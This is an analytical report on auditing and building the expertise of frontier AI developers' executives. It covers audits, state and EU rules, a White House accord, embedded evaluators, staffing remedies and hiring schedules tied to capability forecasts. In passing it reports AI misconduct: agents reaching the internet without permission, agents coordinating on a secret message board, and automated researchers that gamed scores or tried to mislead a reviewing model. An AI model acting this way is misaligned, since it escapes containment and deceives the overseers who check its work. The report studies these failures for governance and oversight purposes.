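The New York Stock Exchange requires the boards of most listed companies to review themselves every year, though Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list, has no such rule. Britain's corporate governance code calls for large listed companies to bring in an outside reviewer at least every three years. An outsider can get directors to admit things they would not say in front of each other. But most reviewers specialise in how boards work and would struggle to tell whether a safety committee had understood a biology evaluation.

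### Internal audit at three levels

Internal audit is standard at banks and listed companies, but when SaferAI scored twelve safety frameworks, it gave seven of them zero for internal audit. In their design study, Gomez and colleagues divide the work a developer's auditors could do into three levels.

At the model level, auditors check claims about the model itself, such as claims that a test accurately measures its dangerous abilities or that a filter holds up under attack. This work requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. At the system level, auditors check the controls around the model, including access to the weights, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this. They can establish whether the company would notice a user bypassing the model's restrictions, but not how often users succeed.

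Governance audits cover who makes decisions and how warnings reach those people. Auditors can do most of this work through interviews and documents, but these may not show whether a company follows its own policies. Equifax, an American credit agency, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it had left a known software flaw unrepaired, which an auditor who read only the policies might have missed.

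Checking executives' expertise is mainly a job for governance audits. Under the study's proposal, auditors would confirm that suitable people make decisions and have the facts they need, and suitability depends partly on what a person understands. One of the study's example governance audits checks whether release decisions give proper weight to a model's hacking abilities. An auditor could extend it by picking one past release, reading the test results and asking the executive who approved the release what would have changed their mind. This would cost more than most governance audits because judging the answer would take specialist knowledge.

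### Staffing, timing and access

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or combine the two. In-house auditors know how the company works, can check later whether managers have fixed problems, and keep sensitive material inside the company. But outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially, and an auditor recruited from the safety team may have to check controls they helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and appears more independent, but it knows less about the company's technology and may also want to sell the company consulting services.

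Under the mixed arrangement, called co-sourcing in the study, a head of audit inside the company decides what to examine and brings in specialists for particular jobs. Gomez and colleagues think this gives developers the most flexibility. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British online bank, went from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

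Co-sourcing, in which internal auditors work with outside specialists, suits an expertise audit particularly well. The internal auditor knows who made a decision and what pressure they were under, while an outside virologist can write the questions for the executive who oversees biological testing. Because the field is small, the virologist may have worked with the executive or may hope to work for the company. The head of audit should ask her about both possibilities before hiring her.

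High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. The profession's standards require the company to reassess its risks at least annually when it draws up the audit plan, and the guidance recommends a quarterly review. An audit plan written in the summer of 2025 would have been out of date by the winter. In August, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which humans were still directing its model closely, but by November it was describing a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

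A sensible schedule for auditing executives' expertise would be a full audit each year and a quick one after a serious incident or a change in a key post. Auditors in other fields complete similar focused reviews in six to eight weeks, which is shorter than the average gap between major model releases. OpenAI's change of safety leader in July 2026 would have been a good reason for a quick audit.

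Gomez and colleagues use four categories of information, based on earlier work about compliance reviews:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as testing methods and system documentation
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as raw results, logs and model weights

An expertise audit needs the first three and a little of the fourth. The auditor has to see raw test results to know whether an executive read them correctly, but doesn't need the weights, which removes the worst security problem. Developers have carefully shared information with outside reviewers before. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models using written answers, interviews and a checklist. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had limited, temporary access to the private reasoning of two OpenAI models.

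The audit report would be sensitive, since a list of what a company's security executives don't understand would be very useful to a thief. The board should get the full version, and anyone else could get a much shorter one.

### Auditors who know less than the people they audit

People who can find subtle flaws in biology evaluations can probably get well-paid jobs designing such evaluations, so audit teams have to compete for them. Most auditors trained in accounting or IT.

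Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in force since January 2025, auditors may take on only work for which they have or can acquire the necessary skills. The head of audit must make sure that the team collectively has the skills to fulfill its charter, or obtain them elsewhere. Each auditor must also keep learning. An audit team can recruit from the team it audits, but auditors are presumed not to be objective about activities they were responsible for in the past 12 months.

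These rules are sensible, but they leave the hardest judgement to the head of audit, who must decide whether the team knows enough about subjects such as alignment. A head of audit who knows little about alignment may get that wrong. The standards do require an outside assessment of the audit function at least every five years. At least one assessor must be a certified internal auditor, but that certificate is evidence of skill in auditing rather than in AI.

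How much this matters depends on what the auditor is checking. An auditor needs no special knowledge to check whether the company set its requirements before it rated anyone, or whether each high rating has two kinds of evidence behind it. Checking whether a rating is correct is much harder. Suppose a developer has given its executives 24 ratings of level 3 or 4, and six of them are too high. An auditor who re-tests six of the 24 at random has an 86% chance of including at least one inflated rating. But if the auditor recognises an inflated rating only half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to 57%.

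A company can reduce the problem by having a specialist prepare an exercise and write down what a good answer looks like, so an ordinary auditor can run it. This works less well for containment, where the best answer to a new threat may be one the specialist hadn't thought of. If the team can't get suitable help, it should give only what auditors call limited assurance, and tell the board which ratings it couldn't check.

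### The January 2026 proposal for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for outside auditors. It proposes that independent organisations use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

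The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, auditors get more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

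Brundage and colleagues emphasise the expertise auditors need, which should include deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Organisations that lack part of it could form consortia. The proposals also include an accreditation scheme with endorsements for particular specialties, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. To protect their independence, auditors would disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving to or from a developer.

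The summary of these principles does not list the competence of the developer's own staff and leaders among the subjects to audit. It could fit within the scope, since auditors would examine how the company makes safety decisions, read governance records and interview staff. An auditor with that access could quite easily find out that an executive had misread a test. But whether anyone checked would depend on the particular audit, so a developer that wants competence assessed should write that into the contract.

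A contract can also narrow an audit. METR and Redwood Research could not analyse the missed warnings of May and June 2026 because OpenAI had limited them to one week in July. People who work inside the company for longer might learn more. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. An evaluator who hears executives discuss a result is better placed than most auditors to notice that they have misunderstood it, but this helps only if she is free to say so.

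### What outsiders can grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed public documents and companies' survey answers, graded each company in six areas, and wrote down their reasons. The final grades are averages of their assessments.

The Future of Life Institute uses only four indicators to grade governance and accountability. On these, it gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. It gave an F to xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

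The reviewers could identify some important gaps from outside the companies. They found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without the agreement of senior executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. At xAI they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. These findings are useful because a company must have a risk officer before anyone can assess that officer's expertise.

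It is much harder to tell from documents whether an existing team is any good. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would make the company safer if the group understands the risks better than the leaders do. That seems likely, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

The 2026 edition also shows how much outsiders can miss. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its wide range of evaluations, using evidence the Institute collected up to 3 June. OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the public didn't know that until much later. The grade may have been fair on the published evidence, but it was a poor guide to whether OpenAI would recognise a dangerous situation during one of those evaluations.

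### What the law tests

No law in this comparison requires a developer to show that its executives understand the risks they manage. Several of the laws regulate processes, and some set requirements for the people who run tests or audits.

| Rule | Status | Does it test expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, only processes |
| California SB 813 | Takes effect in January 2027; voluntary | Yes, but only that of outside verifiers |
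| California AB 1405 | Registry of auditors due by January 2029 | Leaves it open |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, only processes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Leaves it open |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission enforcing the Act since August 2026; signing the Code is voluntary | Yes for evaluators; leaves it open for executives |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Leaves it open |

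California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to CalMatters. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses outside assessors and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the rules. A company could satisfy the governance requirement by describing a committee that meets every month, even if its members understood little of what they read.

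The duty to comply could still make a developer's own commitments on expertise enforceable. If a developer promised in its framework that only people with tested expertise would approve a release, breaking that promise could violate the law, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A cautious company might leave out such a promise for that reason.

California added two laws about auditors in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it takes effect on 1 January. His office said earlier that it sets requirements to ensure these organisations have appropriate expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Nobody has to hire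 one, and the requirements apply to the verifiers, not to executives at those companies. An expert verifier might well notice that an executive lacks expertise, but the law's stated purpose is to assess models and systems.

AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. It includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. According to a California Assembly analysis, a 2025 version of the bill would have required auditors to tell the state which kinds of AI they were qualified to audit and to list any relevant qualifications. If the registry works that way, it will help customers compare what auditors claim about themselves, but it won't test whether the claims are true.

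Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act regulates what developers publish and report. Its most promising feature is the regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already has a competence rule for banks and insurers. The department's cybersecurity regulation requires firms to use qualified security staff and requires their boards to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with the help of advisers if necessary. The rule doesn't define "sufficient understanding", so examiners have to judge it case by case. The RAISE Act doesn't require a similar rule for frontier developers, but New York could adapt this one, and the department has staff with experience applying such a standard.

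Illinois's SB 315 goes further on auditing, requiring annual audits from 2028. The standard auditors apply will determine whether the audits cover expertise. If auditors check a company against its own policies, they will test competence only where those policies mention it. The first audits will also come fairly late, since a developer that keeps up the pace of 2024 could release three or four major models during 2027.

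In Europe, the Code of Practice sets qualifications for evaluators but not for the executives who own risks, who need only be "suitable". The AI Office could formally ask a company why it considers a particular executive suitable, but it does not appear to have done so in the requests reported so far.

The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it can use skills that its own staff lack. But these experts evaluate the model, not the company's executives. European bank supervisors can reject an unsuitable manager, while the AI Office has no comparable power over AI company executives.

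### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Under its four layers, each company will have controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these.

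The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. The internal team must "ensure all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the outside auditor assesses the same thing. The quoted text sets no required level of knowledge for the team, the auditor or the directors, so a committee with no AI expertise could apparently satisfy it.

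The accord also has no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the companies promised to meet regularly and develop shared standards. Requirements about expertise would fit naturally in those standards. But the companies would be writing rules for themselves, and each would have a reason to choose requirements that its own people already meet.

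The administration has since added some pressure. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the administration's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents. On 3 December it met the companies and agreed dates for parts of the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
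|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Because of the order of these steps, a company without a suitable committee could have its managers choose the auditor a month before the directors who are supposed to oversee the audit first meet. American law avoids this for financial audits by making the board's audit committee responsible for appointing the auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, which could choose the auditor.

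Four weeks is also a short time to find a new auditor, so companies will probably turn to testing firms that already work for them. Those firms know the models well, but they have less reason to tell a regular customer that its executives don't understand the test reports.

### Bills in Congress

Congress may later pass binding federal rules. By early December 2026, it was considering three serious proposals: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations, much like those in California's SB 813, while SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies.

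SAFE comes closest to addressing expertise. It would let the government require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" as they automate their research. A person who can't follow the work can hardly provide meaningful oversight, so a regulator could use this wording to demand evidence of competence. The draft had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

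## Ways to close a gap

If auditors find that nobody with authority over containment understands it well enough, the company has to decide how to close the gap. A good place to start is Measure 8.2 of the EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.), which requires a signatory's board and executives to oversee how the company allocates staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk. The allocation must suit the risks that the company's models pose, but the measure sets no minimum amounts.

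Staff and money are the easiest to provide, but they may change little without direct access to research results and computing power. A developer could hire an excellent biologist and give her a team and a generous budget, but show her only the research team's summaries. She would also need her own computing time, because a rare ability shows up only over many runs. Otherwise, she has to borrow it from people who may need it to prepare a launch.

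The list in Measure 8.2 leaves out the power to decide. A company could comply fully with the measure while its executives ignore the advice of a well-staffed, well-informed safety team.

### Seven remedies compared

The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements. Independence here means how freely a person can contradict colleagues who want to go ahead.

| Remedy | Speed | Main cost | Depth | Independence | Gap it suits |
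|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a specialist | Months | High pay | High | Good, if the person reports to someone outside research | A lasting gap in a grave risk |
| Promote someone | Weeks | A vacancy in the old team | High in the subject, often less in management | Weaker if the person must judge former colleagues | The expertise exists but sits too low in the company |
| Train an executive | Days for the basics, years for mastery | Executives' time | Roughly one level | Unchanged | A gap of one level |
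| Reassign staff | Days or weeks | Delayed products | Little new knowledge | Weak, since they return to their old managers | Too few people for work the company already understands |
| Engage outside specialists | Weeks | Fees and the risk of leaks | High, within a narrow subject | Strong at first, weaker if they depend on repeat business | Rare decisions, or a second opinion |
| Change who decides | Immediate | Somebody senior loses power | No new knowledge | Can improve | An expert understands the risk but the decision-maker doesn't |
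| Stop the activity | Immediate | Lost time and revenue | No new knowledge | Unaffected | A grave risk that nobody available can judge |

The fictional developer from the scoring example would need a different remedy for each of its three gaps. In containment, it is two levels short of the highest level, which is too far to make up with a course. It should hire an expert and, until that person starts, run its most capable models without internet access. It is also two levels short in incident law, but serious incidents are rare, so it could keep an outside law firm on call to determine when a reporting deadline has started. In cyber evaluation, it is only one level short and may already employ a good enough evaluator. If so, it could close the gap immediately by requiring that evaluator's signature on every release.

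Stopping work is the remedy companies like least, but a company doesn't have to stop everything. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments had to wait for manual review. A developer could similarly pause work when the person competent to check it is busy or hasn't started yet.

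### Advisers without authority

The scoring method counts only people who have authority over the decision. If the fictional company hires a containment adviser at level 4 but leaves the decision with an executive at level 2, the held level stays at 2 and the gap remains. Giving the adviser authority to stop the work would raise the held level to 4 and close the gap.

A good adviser improves decisions, but an executive at level 2 can't reliably tell when the adviser is right. This is harder to judge when two advisers disagree or a launch is already late.

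Anthropic received expert advice of this kind in May. METR (2026) reviewed what the company's February risk report said about AI research and development, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. METR could publish these criticisms but couldn't make Anthropic redo the analysis or delay a model.

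An adviser with a full veto may block too much if she gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for launches. A reasonable compromise is to let her put work on hold until she agrees or the board overrules her in writing, with someone's name on the decision.

### OpenAI's search for a Head of Preparedness

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry of MIT, in 2023. It later moved him to work on AI reasoning, and other researchers left the team soon after, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness to Strengthen AI Safety* dates Madry's move to mid-2024.

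In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head, with base pay of up to $555,000 a year. It filled the post on 3 February with Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and promised to work with him on changes across the company.

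Less than six months later, in the disputed reorganisation of July 2026, Scandinaro reportedly moved to the risks of self-improving AI and separate leaders took on the other subjects. The advertised job, with one person leading the preparations for every severe risk, therefore seems to have been short-lived.

The hire may have been a good one, and moving an expert to the risk that most worries the company can be sensible. Constantin notes that nobody appears to have lost a job. But the case shows why a company should record its gaps by decision instead of by job title. A record listing the Head of Preparedness post as filled would have looked fine in February and been out of date by August. Recording who judges whether a biological risk and a cyber risk combine would have prompted someone to ask who does that now.

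### Anthropic's temporary move of engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic began temporarily moving roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, a move it disclosed on 31 August. Researchers also rotated out of model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

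Hiring could not have brought in that many people so quickly. These people also knew Anthropic's systems, which a new security engineer might take months to learn. Much of the work, such as retiring old infrastructure and making internal services verify each other's identity, suited them well. The security team knew what it wanted done but lacked the people to do it.

Reassigning people doesn't help when nobody has noticed the problem, as Anthropic found with its outside evaluations. A product engineer with a list of systems to secure has little reason to ask about a partner's sandbox. One containment specialist with the right to inspect every place a model runs might have helped more than another 50 engineers.

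The exit criteria are worth copying, because without them a temporary team tends to return to its old work when a product deadline approaches. They should also cover what happens afterwards, because if 150 people build new defences and then leave, someone has to maintain them.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate a model. The outside evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in testing models. They must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

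One of the two exceptions covers a model at least as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process. The exception applies only if the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, and no other known difference would materially raise the risk.

The other exception covers a company that can't find qualified outside evaluators. The company must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If it still can't appoint one, it may continue without outside tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

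The Code doesn't specify how large that allowance should be. An honest company would probably add safeguards or release the model to fewer customers at first. A less honest one could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, wait four weeks and report that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms as well as the advertisement.

Searching for outside evaluators for 20 business days and then testing for another 20 takes eight weeks, about half the average time between major models in the 2024 figures. The Code has no similar exception for the company's own evaluators, so a developer can't use a shortage of outside evaluators to excuse a weak internal team.

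Even qualified evaluators face scientific limits. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who helped draft the Code's safety chapter, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests are less accurate for systems of many agents than for a single model, because more things can affect the result. Outside evaluators might have spotted the faulty containment in the Hugging Face hack, but they could not have reliably predicted what the hundreds of cooperating agents involved would do.

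### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies have made progress, but on quite different terms.

| Evaluator | Host | Work | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of the company's own risk assessors | METR can publish, subject to narrow redactions |
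| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | Reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers | Apollo can publish, subject to redactions and limits on what staff tell it |

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed.

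Anthropic made a more awkward choice for its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, which it will pay directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will do the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that other evaluators have argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fees, but it still has a partnership to protect. METR accepts no payment from developers, though they give it free use of their models.

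OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, since each evaluator receives only what its study needs.

One of Apollo's conditions is that it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This would seriously limit an audit of expertise, because auditors learn what an executive understood mainly by talking to people. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers still won't learn what the executive had misunderstood.

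Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

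More access can produce better evidence. METR had about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data for a report it published in November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration came from AI itself, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had accused the February risk report of missing a possibility close to this one. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the project was separate from the September pledge.

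The arrangements are still small and voluntary. Six people working for four months amounts to two years of one person's work, which is little for a very complicated company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasts METR's six staff with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. Developers can also still turn evaluators away. Two days before Amodei's pledge, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

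The main weakness of embedded evaluators as a way to close a gap is that they have no authority over decisions. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a finding, which gives it more influence than most advisers have, but it can't delay a launch. An executive who doesn't understand the risk still decides whether to approve the launch.

### A small market for specialists

Good figures on the number of AI safety specialists are hard to find. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on safety. The safety figure looks too low. In August 2026 a single study at Anthropic recruited 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of ten problems. If the film were right, those 28 would be more than 14% of the world's safety specialists.

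Even so, the shortage is probably real. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe progress in alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. They were introducing a system to automate such research, so they had a reason to stress the problem. Security employs millions of people worldwide, far more than alignment does, but very few of them have had to contain an AI agent.

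In a market this small, developers often recruit from each other. Scandinaro worked at Google DeepMind until May 2025, then at Anthropic until February 2026, and then at OpenAI. Such moves spread good practice, and people should be free to make them, but they don't add to the number of safety specialists. When OpenAI fills a post from Anthropic, Anthropic may have a new gap. The supply grows only when companies train people or recruit them from neighbouring fields such as biology and aviation safety. Anthropic's fellowship programme is one way to do this, and the lead researcher on the August study came through it.

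The shortage affects outside evaluators too. METR investigated the Hugging Face hack, is due to review Anthropic's incidents, has staff inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four partners. If METR lost a few senior people, outside checks on both companies would suffer. An error in its methods could also mislead both companies at once.

Pay is only part of retention. CNBC reports that researchers left Anthropic and voiced fears about existential threats before Amodei wrote his essay, and a higher salary would have done little to ease those fears. Specialists may be more likely to stay if they can see the evidence and sometimes win an argument about a launch. This is another reason to give them the information, computing power and authority their jobs need.

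A company should plan for its best people to leave. Many banks make staff in sensitive posts take two weeks off in a row, to expose any fraud they are hiding. A developer could use the same rule to find where it depends on one person. If nobody can judge a containment problem while the head of security is on holiday, the company can start preparing a deputy before the head of security leaves for good.

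### What automated researchers can supply

AI systems might do some of the missing work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Groups of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature and proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model. They tried it, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

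For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined three to five tests for each problem using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 5% on a third would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only about 32%. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving its result on one test and neglecting the rest.

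The agents improved the models on all ten problems, and the gains carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had never seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, according to Anthropic, while the methods of six experienced researchers closed 20%. Five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips that trained the models. One of the human researchers cost up to $1,200 for one day, at $150 an hour.

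The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck pushes it up. The researchers were also testing their own company's product. The study does show that agents can do a lot of useful work on a problem that somebody has already defined and learned to measure.

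Many problems at frontier developers have no established test. Before the summer of 2026, for example, nobody had a test for agents that organise themselves on a secret message board. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks with clear right answers from tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. The second kind includes deciding whether a test result is any guide to real behaviour, and whether there is enough evidence to call a model safe. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.

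Evidence from several studies is particularly hard to combine. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if they share one flawed assumption, it could be close to 10%. Agents built on the same model are quite likely to share assumptions, so three reassuring reports from them may give an executive little more evidence than one.

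The agents also sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, which was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers warn that a future agent might try harder to avoid detection.

Checking agents' work is slow even when nothing is wrong. Arcadia Impact, which has run similar experiments, reports that each run produces a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and that researchers who read them often misunderstand them. A company that replaces ten researchers with agents may need several of them back to read the output.

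Automated researchers therefore help most when a team is short of time. They can run experiments that a small team would never get to, freeing its members for harder questions. People still have to choose what to measure, check whether a better score reflects a real change in the model, and decide whether the evidence justifies a release. When the risk is grave, the person who decides on the release should be at level 3 or 4 in alignment and have the authority to block it. Today's researchers are the most likely candidates for that job in a few years, so a developer that stops hiring them because agents are cheaper may later have nobody to promote into it.

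## Tying hiring to development plans

Every way of closing an expertise gap takes time, and a specialist who arrives after a model has crossed a capability threshold can't help the developer prepare for it. To know when to start looking for a specialist, the developer has to estimate when its models will cross the next threshold. Signatories of the EU Code have already promised to make that estimate.

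### From a forecast to a hiring date

Measure 1.1 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a signatory that has sorted a risk into tiers to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made with other developers, but the company must explain its assumptions. It must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. The framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for managing the risks, but Measure 1.1 doesn't require the company to estimate how long it would take to fill an empty post.

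METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies writing such a document, leaves blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates of when the model will cross the threshold. Hiring plans should use the 10th percentile date, because the model has only a 10% chance of crossing the threshold before then, compared with an even chance of crossing it before the 50th percentile date. Even so, if a company tracks four independent risks and plans for the 10th percentile date of each, the chance that at least one arrives early is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

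A forecast also needs a measurable threshold. METR's example for cyber offence is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The leading models of 2026 have probably passed that mark, but suppose a developer is further behind and its best model manages two-hour challenges. Getting from two hours to eight takes two doublings, which would take 10 months if the length doubles every five months, or seven months if it doubles every three and a half.

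The company can turn these dates into a deadline with a simple rule, which is an illustration and not an industry standard:

latest start of hiring = earliest plausible threshold date − recruitment − induction − time to build safeguards

Suppose that recruitment takes four months, induction two and the safeguards five. With the central forecast of 10 months, the result is:

10 − 4 − 2 − 5 = −1

The search is already one month late. With the earlier date of seven months, it is four months late:

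7 − 4 − 2 − 5 = −4

The rule uses the earliest plausible date, so the company should act as if it were four months late. The rule assumes that nobody can start on the safeguards until the new specialist has settled in. That is true if nobody else knows what to build, but the company may be able to find someone who does.

| Plan | Safeguards ready | If the threshold comes in month 10 | If it comes in month 7 |
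|---|---|---|---|
| Hire and wait | Month 11 | 1 month late | 4 months late |
| Use an outside specialist until the new hire is ready | Month 7 | 3 months early | Just in time |
| Reassign engineers who know the company's systems | Month 8 | 2 months early | 1 month late |
| Hire, and postpone the training run by four months | Month 11 | 3 months early | Just in time |

The table assumes that the outside specialist takes a month to bring in and another to learn the systems. The engineers are available immediately and need only a month to prepare, but they take seven months to build the safeguards because they know less about the subject. Under either plan, the company should recruit a permanent specialist who will be ready in month 6 to check the work and then maintain it.

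Postponing the training run helps only if that run would take the company over the threshold. Staff might instead get an existing model across it with better tools or more computing time.

Some posts must be filled earlier than others because METR's template requires some safeguards before the company develops a model at a given tier, and others before employees use it or before release. In the cyber example, the company must be able to stop most thieves before it develops the model, but it can wait until release to check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking help. It therefore has to fill the security post before training starts. If training takes two months, the company has to start looking for a security specialist two months before the date given by the rule.

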